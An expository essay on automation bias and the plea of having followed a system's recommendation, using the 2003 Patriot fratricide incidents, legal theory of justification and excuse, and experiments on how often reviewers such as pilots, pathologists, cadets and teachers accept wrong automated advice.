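# Automation bias in human reviewers and the defence of having followed an algorithm's recommendation

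## The plea of having followed the system's recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer system's output when available evidence contradicts it. Psychologists have long studied it in pilots, but it can arise wherever a person checks a machine's recommendations, including in hospitals, police forces, benefits offices and weapons crews. When that person accepts wrong advice and someone is harmed, an obvious plea is "I followed the system". Soldiers have long made a similar plea about their superiors' orders. The person can mean that the act was right, that it was wrong but blameless, or that no offence took place, and whether the plea works depends on which of these they mean.

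The software in these cases is a decision-support system, which supplies analysis or recommendations to the reviewer, the person who decides. A recommendation proposes a classification or an action, and the reviewer can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect.

### The Patriot incident of March 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, and the battery fired to protect itself.

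The official British account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and their decision to fire complied with their rules of engagement. The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

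Most of the failures occurred before that minute began. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were based on the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", with little attention to spotting false alarms. The Board named eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), the defence minister who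 reported the findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame".

American investigators took a similar view of the crew. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, examined why Patriot was so poorly suited to the war. Its largely automatic protocol made sense for heavy missile attacks, but the crews had nine ballistic-missile engagements in 30 days, among some 41,000 coalition sorties, or about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Suppose a system caught every real missile and wrongly flagged only one friendly flight in 4,000. About half of its alarms would still be wrong. A crew could therefore have good grounds for thinking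 the system very accurate and still trust a particular alarm far too much.

Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, notes that writers often cite the shoot-down as an example of automation bias. It is an imperfect example because the crew had little contrary evidence in front of them, and the silent IFF seemed to confirm the classification. Coco's definition still covers the case, since it includes information that a person could have found by searching properly. But the incident is at least as good an example of automation complacency, in which a person checks a system less because they assume that it is working correctly. The difference affects the plea because someone who overlooked a warning on the next screen is more blameworthy than someone whose screens all agreed.

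### Kinds of error and kinds of control

The crew made a commission error when they accepted the classification, which means they acted on a system's wrong recommendation. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no alert, as when a pilot misses an engine fire that the detector also missed.

People can also err through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice when it is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives an example of lost trust from the 1980s, when a radiation-therapy machine called Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to safety, that she tended to ignore them, and she failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. (The encyclopedia also counts too little reliance as "automation bias",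 a term Coco uses only for too much.) Distrust can also be right. Coco recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm and did nothing. If the missiles had been real, the same decision would have been a catastrophic case of aversion, so telling reviewers to be more sceptical can't be the whole remedy.

How much a reviewer has to do depends on the form of control. A human "in the loop" must approve the system's proposal before anything happens. A human "on the loop" watches the system act and can veto it. Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system allows both. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. In either mode, the operator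 can still abort the missile in flight. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew that fired on the Tornado as deciding to launch, which sounds like control in the loop, but Hawley traces the accident to the Army's habit of relying on automatic mode.

A second shoot-down in the same war was more clearly an on-the-loop failure. Hawley writes that after the Tornado shoot-down, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that they could check a target again before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries below were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor detected a US Navy F-18 instead of a ballistic missile and destroyed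 it, killing the pilot.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight. In the Tornado case, by contrast, investigators cleared the people who had approved the launch. The difference is odd, because people commonly find it easier to blame an act than an omission. Two cases prove little, but they are a reason not to assume that a reviewer on the loop carries less responsibility than one in the loop.

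### Three answers an operator might give

The operator who shot down the Tornado might offer a justification, a defence that says the act was permissible in the circumstances. The operator would then argue that firing was right given what the crew knew, since a missile seemed to be coming at them and they defended themselves. Or the operator might offer an excuse, admitting that it was wrong to kill two allied airmen but denying deserving blame for it, given the minute the crew had to decide, their training and the missing IFF reply.

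In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin explained that someone who justifies an act wants the accuser to stop disapproving of it, while someone who offers an excuse wants to be held not responsible, or at least not fully responsible. Austin also imagined a man who sets out to shoot his own donkey and kills his neighbour's. If he confused the two animals, he shot it by mistake, but if they moved as he fired, he shot it by accident. The Patriot crew made a mistake in this sense, because they hit what they aimed at but were wrong about what it was. The downing of the F-18 was closer to an accident, because the tactical director had not meant to fire at all. Austin warned that few excuses clear a person completely. An operator who says "I trusted the screen" may escape a charge of recklessness only by admitting to not having checked.

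It is hard to say whether the crew that fired on the Tornado has a justification or an excuse, because there was no missile. If an act is permissible whenever it would look right to a reasonable person in the crew's position, then "perceived self-defense" is a justification. If permissibility depends on the facts, the crew only reasonably believed they had good reason to fire, and their plea is an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* describes a view on which justified people have undefeated reasons for what they do, while excused people lack such reasons but live up to what others can reasonably expect of them. A missile that wasn't there is hard to count as a reason, so on this view the plea seems to be an excuse. The matter is not settled, and Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, remarks on how hard theorists have found it to agree on what distinguishes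 the two.

The operator's third reply is to deny the mental element. Many offences consist of conduct plus a state of mind, and the prosecution has to prove both. In the standard case, a person *intends* a result when they act in order to bring it about. They are *reckless* when they knowingly run an unjustified risk. They are *negligent* when they fail to take the care a reasonable person would take, even if they are unaware of the risk. An operator who believed the target was a missile did not intend to kill airmen. Lawyers call such a false belief a mistake of fact, and where it removes the required state of mind, there is no offence. Coco concludes that if the crew had shot down a civilian airliner, the machine's error would usually rule out the knowledge and intent needed for the crime of attacking civilians under the statute of the International Criminal Court.

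This reply differs from a plea of insanity. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, gives the example of a man whose new medicine left him with no idea what he was doing, and classes that as a denial of responsibility. Automation bias has a less drastic effect. The Patriot crew could still weigh reasons, but they were relying on bad information.

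### Punishment, compensation and apology

Gardner asks why the three replies need to be distinguished, since any of them can end in acquittal. Part of the answer is that they affect punishment differently. A denial of intent defeats only the charges that require intent, so the operator could still be charged with recklessness or negligence if the law has a suitable offence. A justification or excuse, where it applies, covers more charges, and it can reduce the sentence even if it fails at trial. The distinction also affects what other people may do. The encyclopedia entry *Justification* explains that the law allows self-defence against an attacker who has only an excuse, but not against one whose attack is justified.

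Compensation depends more on the victims' position than on the operator's state of mind. A person who harms an innocent bystander to prevent something worse may be justified, but on a common view, set out in *Theories of Criminal Law*, they still wrong the bystander, whose right is outweighed but still exists. The Tornado's crew had threatened nobody, so even if the operator was completely justified, someone, though not necessarily the operator, may owe their families compensation. An excuse leaves more room for such a claim, because it concedes that the act was wrong. Central Command's finding of no negligence concerns discipline and does not settle what the families were due.

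An apology goes naturally with an excuse, because an excuse admits that the act was wrong. Someone who claims a justification may feel terrible regret and owe a full explanation, but does not think they did wrong. Gardner observes that both pleas let people defend their own reasonableness, which a denial of responsibility does not. A defendant may prefer an excuse such as provocation to a plea of mental illness for the sake of self-respect, even if pleading illness would make it easier to avoid conviction. Denying the mental element leaves the moral question open. A bereaved family who hear "I never intended it" learn little more than that the killing was not murder.

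### Why automation bias both helps and hurts the plea

Hawley's account makes the excuse look strong. He argues that people are very poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and the general who asked for help after the shoot-downs described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had set out the danger in an unpublished paper in 1992, and after the war a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot. If a psychologist could foresee the error eleven years ahead, without knowing who would be on duty, it is hard to treat it as the operator's personal failing.

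But the reviewer was there to catch exactly this error. If the recommendations were always right, nobody would need a person to approve them. A night watchman who falls asleep has an understandable explanation, but employers do not usually accept it, because his job was to stay awake. The employer has less reason to reject that explanation if the watchman had worked for a day and a night without relief and had been trained to assume that the doors were locked.

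*Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three conditions that most philosophers require before they hold someone responsible: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The Patriot operator clearly meets the first. The other two are doubtful, because the system supplied most of what the operator knew, and the operator had about a minute to refuse its recommendation, after training that rewarded speed. *Machine Failing* (2024) does not deny that human error played a part, but it argues that procurement officials and contractors had already shaped the risk through their choices about software development.

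The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control. Hawley doubts that operators can provide it. He says that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation", and that such a system in the hands of a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. If he is right, the operator has a better excuse, and the people who relied on having an operator there have more to justify.

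## Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

Psychologists have been trying since the early 1990s to explain why people are, as Hawley remarked, poor at watching a nearly perfect machine. Most of their experiments give people a simulator, an automated aid that is usually right, and instruments that show when it is wrong. This work matters to the defence of having followed a recommendation because a reviewer who never looked at the instruments has made a different mistake from one who looked and believed the aid anyway.

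### Between the output and the decision

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka put the following case to students. A pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. A flight computer message indicates that engine 1 is on fire and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. To keep the good engine running, the pilot has to notice the gauges as well as the message, find the readings that matter, weigh them against the message, and act on the result.

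A pilot may never notice the evidence that the computer is wrong. The computer's message flashes, while the gauges sit among many other instruments, and a pilot who has come to rely on the computer to detect problems may stop scanning the gauges. If the computer misses a fire, nothing prompts the pilot to start looking, so omission errors are mostly failures of attention.

Even an alert pilot may look up nothing more after an automated message, or may stop at the first reading that seems to agree with it, because the message already supplies an answer and checking it takes effort. The Patriot crew did check by sending an IFF query, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the system's answer.

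Weighing goes wrong when the reviewer has both pieces of information and gives the system's output too much influence. Researchers measure this influence with the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first puts the share of tumour cells in an image at 40%, then sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%. The pathologist has moved halfway towards the AI's figure, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 28 trained pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Using a related statistical model, they found that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first figure did. Splitting the difference between two independent and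 well-meant estimates is usually sensible, but it becomes a problem when the reviewer gives a bad estimate the same weight as a good one.

Finally, a reviewer can weigh the evidence correctly and still accept the recommendation. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict future behaviour but preferred to use them anyway, because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, since these users did not overestimate the tools.

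### Shortcut or misplaced trust

Psychologists have offered two main explanations of automation bias. Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues developed one in the 1990s. They described the bias as using the system's output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. This explanation draws on the idea that people are "cognitive misers", who try to spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can. A reviewer would then accept the system's output because it is the easiest answer available, even without thinking highly of the system.

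The other explanation is overtrust, which means relying on a system more than its performance warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and traced both to overtrust. A system's reputation can be enough to produce it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe work by Dzindolet and others in which most participants expected an automated aid to do far better than a human assistant. The researchers told participants that the aid had made twice as many errors as the participants themselves, and participants trusted it more when the researchers also explained why an aid might err.

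The two explanations overlap, since Parasuraman and Manzey also give attention a central role, but the explanations predict different results when a reviewer sees contrary evidence. If the output replaces the reviewer's own search for evidence, showing the reviewer a contrary gauge reading should largely eliminate the error. If the reviewer overtrusts the system, the reading may change nothing, because the reviewer can conclude that the gauge is faulty. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when a person follows a system without looking at accessible contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when a person follows it after attending to that evidence. They argue that the two deserve different moral criticism.

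### The early experiments in aviation and medicine

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, tested an automated checklist with pilots in a flight simulator. During a simulated engine fire, the checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. Because some pilots made the error without automated advice, the gap of 50 percentage points is a better measure of the automation's effect than the 75%.

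Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published a more tightly controlled experiment in 1999, which Skitka also describes in the NASA report. They had 80 undergraduates complete eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and for another six it recommended a response that conflicted with the instrument readings.

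The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while the unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Even so, the aided students did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for the unaided students. Someone who always followed the aid would have scored 88, which is better than the unaided students did and almost as good as the aided students, so the aided students' own checking added very little. Yet a student who checked every message against the instruments could have caught every wrong directive. A manager who saw only the total scores would conclude that the aid was a success and have no reason to suspect that the students had largely stopped checking it.

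Overtrust does not fully explain these results. On average, the students estimated that the aid's directives were right 82% of the time. The true figure was 94%, so they followed its wrong directives even though they underestimated its accuracy. However, students who gave lower estimates made fewer errors. Students who made more commission errors also tended to agree more strongly that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the task (a correlation of 0.66). This is close to the defence of having followed an algorithm's recommendation, but the students answered the questionnaire after the task, and some may have been explaining their errors away.

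In a similar test in 2017, Lyell and colleagues asked 120 final-year medical students to prescribe drugs on a simulated electronic system, and varied how complex the tasks were and whether anyone interrupted the students. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, wrong advice in the simpler scenarios increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with prescribing without decision support. The students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice. This fits the shortcut explanation, and because the scenarios were simple, task difficulty is unlikely to explain the errors.

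### Reviewers who had seen the contrary evidence

Skitka tested the shortcut explanation by removing the need to search. Seventy students read 18 versions of the engine-fire case, with the computer's message and the gauge readings side by side, and chose which engine to shut down in each. Skitka told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were (50%, 80% or 90%) and whether an airport was near. She scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Students generally chose whichever source was more reliable. Two more scenarios, about a car and a nuclear reactor, also produced averages close to zero. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and discounting what they saw.

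Skitka had told the students exactly how well the computer performed, so this was not a fair test of overtrust. Few reviewers outside a laboratory know this about the system they use, and fewer still know it for the kind of case they are reviewing.

A Berlin experiment came closer to the work of a real reviewer. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to run the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. For 42 of them, an aid diagnosed each fault, and the researchers warned these students to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the computer logged which readings each student opened. After 18 correct diagnoses in the main experiment, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Of the 14 students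 without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Seven of the 18 had skipped some of the readings they needed, while the other 11 had opened every one. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading, but those who missed it spent no more time than when the aid was right. Some of the 11 may have looked at the numbers without taking them in, and others may have noticed the contradiction and dismissed it, but a record of clicks cannot show which happened. After a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues concluded that people can make commission errors because they check incompletely, look without paying attention, or actively discount what they see. Similarly, an audit log can show an investigator that a reviewer opened a file, but not whether the reviewer understood it.

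Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found clearer evidence of discounting, because they had people form their own judgment first. Players in their game saw a stranger's past choices, predicted what the stranger would do, and then decided whether to cooperate. In the fourth of six rounds, some players received advice presented as coming from an AI or an expert. Jovchevski and colleagues report the results for players who had judged the stranger very likely not to cooperate. In the control group, 6% of these players cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who received "AI" advice to cooperate. Advice from an "expert" had no significant effect. Klingbeil and colleagues also found that such overreliance frequently had undesired effects on third parties.

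Overtrust can explain that jump, but failure to search cannot, because these players had studied the record and drawn a conclusion from it. The players may, however, have been unsure of themselves and reasonably deferred to a better judge. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's performance warrants, however unsure the user feels. Their example is a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. The officer knows that the scoring system was built on data with too few such people, yet still accepts its high-risk label. This answer is convincing for the officer, who knows about the defect, but less convincing for the players if they had no way to judge the advice. More than half of the players also stuck to their own view.

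The two explanations may well apply to different situations. Jovchevski and colleagues note that, in an early study by Skitka's group, people who believed computers were superior were much more likely to follow wrong advice. The contrary data in that study were easy to see. In later work, where such data took more effort to obtain, the link was weak. So people seem to err mainly because they don't check when checking is laborious, while their trust in the system matters more when the contrary evidence is easy to see.

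### Conditions that strengthen the bias

A system's good record makes its rare errors harder to catch. Coco notes that a long run of accurate performance can give operators a false sense of security, and that people tend to trust a machine more when they have less to do themselves. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which participants who had never seen the aid fail in training checked its diagnoses less thoroughly. A single failure had a stronger effect on behaviour than a run of successes. Reviewers of the most reliable systems may rarely see a failure before a consequential one occurs.

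Workload has a less uniform effect. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. But a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, found automation bias even in people doing a single task, such as looking for cancer on a scan or interpreting a heart trace. Experience does not reliably protect people either. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but in a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

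Wrong advice seems to do more harm when it recommends an action than when it only describes the situation, though the evidence is divided. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots whose aircraft were icing up. One aid showed where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Wrong information made the pilots perform worse with either aid, but more so with the one that recommended a response. Manzey and colleagues found no such difference in their own experiment. The wrong diagnosis misled 43% of students whose aid only diagnosed the fault, 50% of those whose aid also listed the necessary actions, and 36% of those whose aid would carry out the actions once they confirmed. With 14 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

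Some of what looks like deference to a computer may be a preference for taking action. In Skitka's reactor scenario, students leaned towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown and the gauges looked normal (average score 0.36). When the gauges indicated trouble and the computer did not, they leaned towards the gauges by almost the same amount (−0.38). In the flight-simulator experiments, the aid always recommended an action, while the instruments generally implied that no action, or a different one, was needed. Those experiments may therefore have overstated how much people defer to a computer.

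People also check less when checking takes more effort. In the Berlin experiment, while the aid was still reliable, students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for faults that required two readings. This fell to 93.1% for faults that required three or four, and to 91.1% for those that also required the student to intervene in the system. The declines were small, but the students had just heard an explicit warning to check. The decline for the hardest faults was steepest among students whose aid would carry out the whole repair once they confirmed it. Most of them looked at the readings but skipped the extra interventions.

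Some researchers have found that people rely more on automation under time limits, as one would expect when they have less opportunity to check, but others have found that they rely on it less. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathologists a time limit on half the images. Wrong AI advice did not overturn correct judgments more often under the limit, but when it did, the final estimates were further from the truth. The pathologists also relied more on the AI's figures when time was limited. The effect of time pressure may depend on the task, and a single experiment with 28 experts cannot settle the question.

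A reviewer with too much work or too little time may have no real chance to check a recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues do not call the resulting errors automation bias, because they do not count contrary evidence as accessible if the system's design or the workload makes it unreasonably hard to find. They also require that someone with the right expertise could recognise the evidence as contradictory. Coco's wider definition could still cover a rushed approval, depending on how much searching it was reasonable to expect in the time available.

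## How often reviewers follow wrong advice, and what reduces it

The defence of having followed an algorithm's recommendation depends partly on how common the error is. A reviewer who accepted a wrong recommendation is harder to excuse if only one in twenty trained reviewers would have accepted it than if fifteen in twenty would have. Published rates of following wrong advice range from about 4% to well over half, partly because researchers count different things.

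### What to count

The most direct measure is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers accept. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this over-reliance, and calls the rejection of correct advice under-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calculates over-reliance only from cases where the AI was wrong, and under-reliance only from cases where it was right. Researchers who divide by all cases get much lower figures for the same behaviour.

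A reviewer who accepts wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. Some researchers therefore record a first judgment, show the advice, and count how often reviewers abandon a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) instead measures how often people keep their own correct answer when the AI disagrees. Counting changes of mind comes closest to measuring the harm the advice did. But writing down an answer first may make people harder to mislead, which would lower the rate being measured.

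Rejecting correct advice matters more than it may seem to, because most advice is correct. Suppose a benefits office uses a system that gets 10 claims wrong in every 1,000. A reviewer who corrects 70% of the system's errors but also changes 5% of its correct outputs to wrong ones would fix 7 of those claims and introduce about 50 new errors.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer changes |
|---|---|---|
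| 990 correct outputs | about 940 stay correct | about 50 become wrong |
| 10 wrong outputs | 3 stay wrong | 7 become correct |

The reviewer removes 7 errors and adds about 50, so the office ends up with about 53 wrong decisions instead of 10. On a simple count, this office would do better with no reviewer, even though most people would call someone who catches 70% of errors a good reviewer.

More generally, let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

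*pc* > (1 − *p*)*s*, which is the same as *p* > *s* ÷ (*c* + *s*).

A reviewer who corrects 70% of the system's wrong recommendations (*c* = 0.7) and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct ones (*s* = 0.05) reduces total errors only if the system is wrong more than about 6.7% of the time. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, this reviewer removes 70 errors per 1,000 recommendations and adds 45.

This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad, and they seldom are. If the system's errors cut off people's income and the reviewer's errors only delay a payment, correcting 7 of the first kind may justify making 50 of the second. But overriding the system can also be the deadlier mistake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified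 the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

### Pathologists, cadets and teachers

In Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment, experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate in view. This produced 560 assisted estimates. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that a tissue sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing wrong AI advice, and in 29 cases, an expert corrected a wrong first estimate after seeing correct AI advice.

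Rosbach and colleagues found that experts abandoned a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 estimates, and they report this as an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 include estimates where the AI was right and others where the expert was wrong from the start. The rate must be higher among the cases where wrong advice could have overturned a correct judgment. On the other hand, 38 may be too many, because some of the reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency. People don't always judge the same image the same way twice, and no group repeated the task without the AI for comparison.

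On the 25% question, the experts who adopted the AI's view became slightly less accurate overall. Their percentage estimates still improved on average. Without a time limit, the typical estimate was 13.6 percentage points from the truth when the experts worked alone and 11.7 points away when they used the AI.

The cadet experiment shows even more clearly how much the denominator matters. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public who had taken the same test in 2022. The public sample came from nine countries, and everyone in it was 25 or under and had some university education. Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The main analysis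 covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of all these trials, and the cadets in 3.9%, but the AI was right in about half of the trials. The rates for only the trials in which the AI was wrong were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

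Kahn and colleagues also report that rejecting correct advice was far more common than following wrong advice, at 45.1% of trials for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. These figures are doubtful. The AI was right about half the time, so they imply that participants rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. But the cadets had scored 77% in practice, so their first answer must already have agreed with the AI in most trials where it was right. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted the first answer, but their 516 cadet trials are about as many as the easy rounds with any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%, or about 519). The "aversion" figure therefore probably includes many people whose first answer already matched the advice. Aversion may still have been more common than automation bias, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

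The gap between cadets and public is more convincing, though its cause is unclear. The public scored only 52% in practice, about the same as guessing, so they had little judgment of their own to rely on. But the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way, while the public changed theirs almost equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference between the groups, but the cadets also took the test three years after the public and knew more about AI.

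*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers in Greece reviewed the same student work with a deliberately wrong mark. Some teachers saw a mark that was too harsh, and others saw one that was too lenient. Some believed that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. The researchers measured how far each teacher's revised mark remained from an objective rating. When the original mark was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger among teachers who believed it came from an AI. When it was too lenient, the believed source made no detectable difference.

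The 22% can't be compared with the pathologists' 7% or the cadets' 8.3% because it is a difference between two gaps, not a share of teachers. It measures only how much more teachers deferred to an AI than to a human colleague, and they may have deferred to both. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers' belief that a harsh algorithm was more able and more responsible for the result. As Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." For students, this error is worse than deferring too much to a lenient algorithm.

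### Why the rates differ so much

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammography experiment that produced far higher rates than any of these. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

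These percentages count only cases where the advice was wrong, which partly explains the contrast with Rosbach and colleagues' results. The early run of correct suggestions probably contributed too, as did the task, because radiologists choosing between neighbouring categories on a rating scale have no guide that settles which one is right.

Skill at the task generally helps reviewers resist wrong advice. Very experienced radiologists did better than inexperienced ones, and in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors followed wrong AI labels less often than members of the public recruited online. Confidence with technology does not appear to help. According to Monash Business School, the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark were younger, had postgraduate qualifications or described themselves as confident with technology. The most enthusiastic users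 of a system may therefore be the wrong people to supervise it.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from the largest of the recent experiments. Its 2,784 participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, and either accepted each figure or flagged it as wrong. Some had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or any other demographic factor, and sceptics caught more errors. Sceptics may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read, so making people sceptical would not necessarily make them better reviewers.

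Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, even though the extra work was small because the correct number was in the table in front of them. In many offices, disagreeing takes much more work, because reviewers have to complete a form or persuade a supervisor.

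The advice was also wrong at different rates in these studies, about half the time for the cadets and in 30% of the mammograms that followed the initial run. Researchers need many wrong recommendations to measure how often reviewers follow them, but few organisations would keep a system that was wrong so often. Earlier experiments on reliable aids suggest that reviewers who rarely meet an error may be worse at catching one. The laboratory rates could therefore understate how often reviewers would follow wrong advice from a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases.

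No patient, student or airliner depended on the answers in these experiments. People may check more carefully when someone could get hurt, and so follow wrong advice less often. But at work they may also be more tired, more often interrupted and more worried about contradicting an official system. None of these experiments can separate those effects.

### Accountability, bonuses and warnings

In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions afterwards made fewer errors with an automated aid. In the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they were accountable did not have this effect, but pilots who *felt* accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

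These findings are a reason not to accept the defence too readily, since a reviewer who knows that "I followed the system" will always succeed has less reason to check. But the effect of accountability depends on what reviewers have to answer for. If managers question only the people who override the system, reviewers will accept its recommendations more often instead of checking them more. The students in the 2000 experiment faced an interview about their accuracy, not about why they had departed from an official recommendation.

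Money seems to have less effect. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for high accuracy, and it made no meaningful difference. A little typing did change people's behaviour, possibly because it came up at the moment of disagreement, while the bonus was a distant reward for the whole task. Beck and colleagues also expected people who saw three wrong figures at the start to be more careful afterwards than people who saw three correct ones, but found no meaningful difference.

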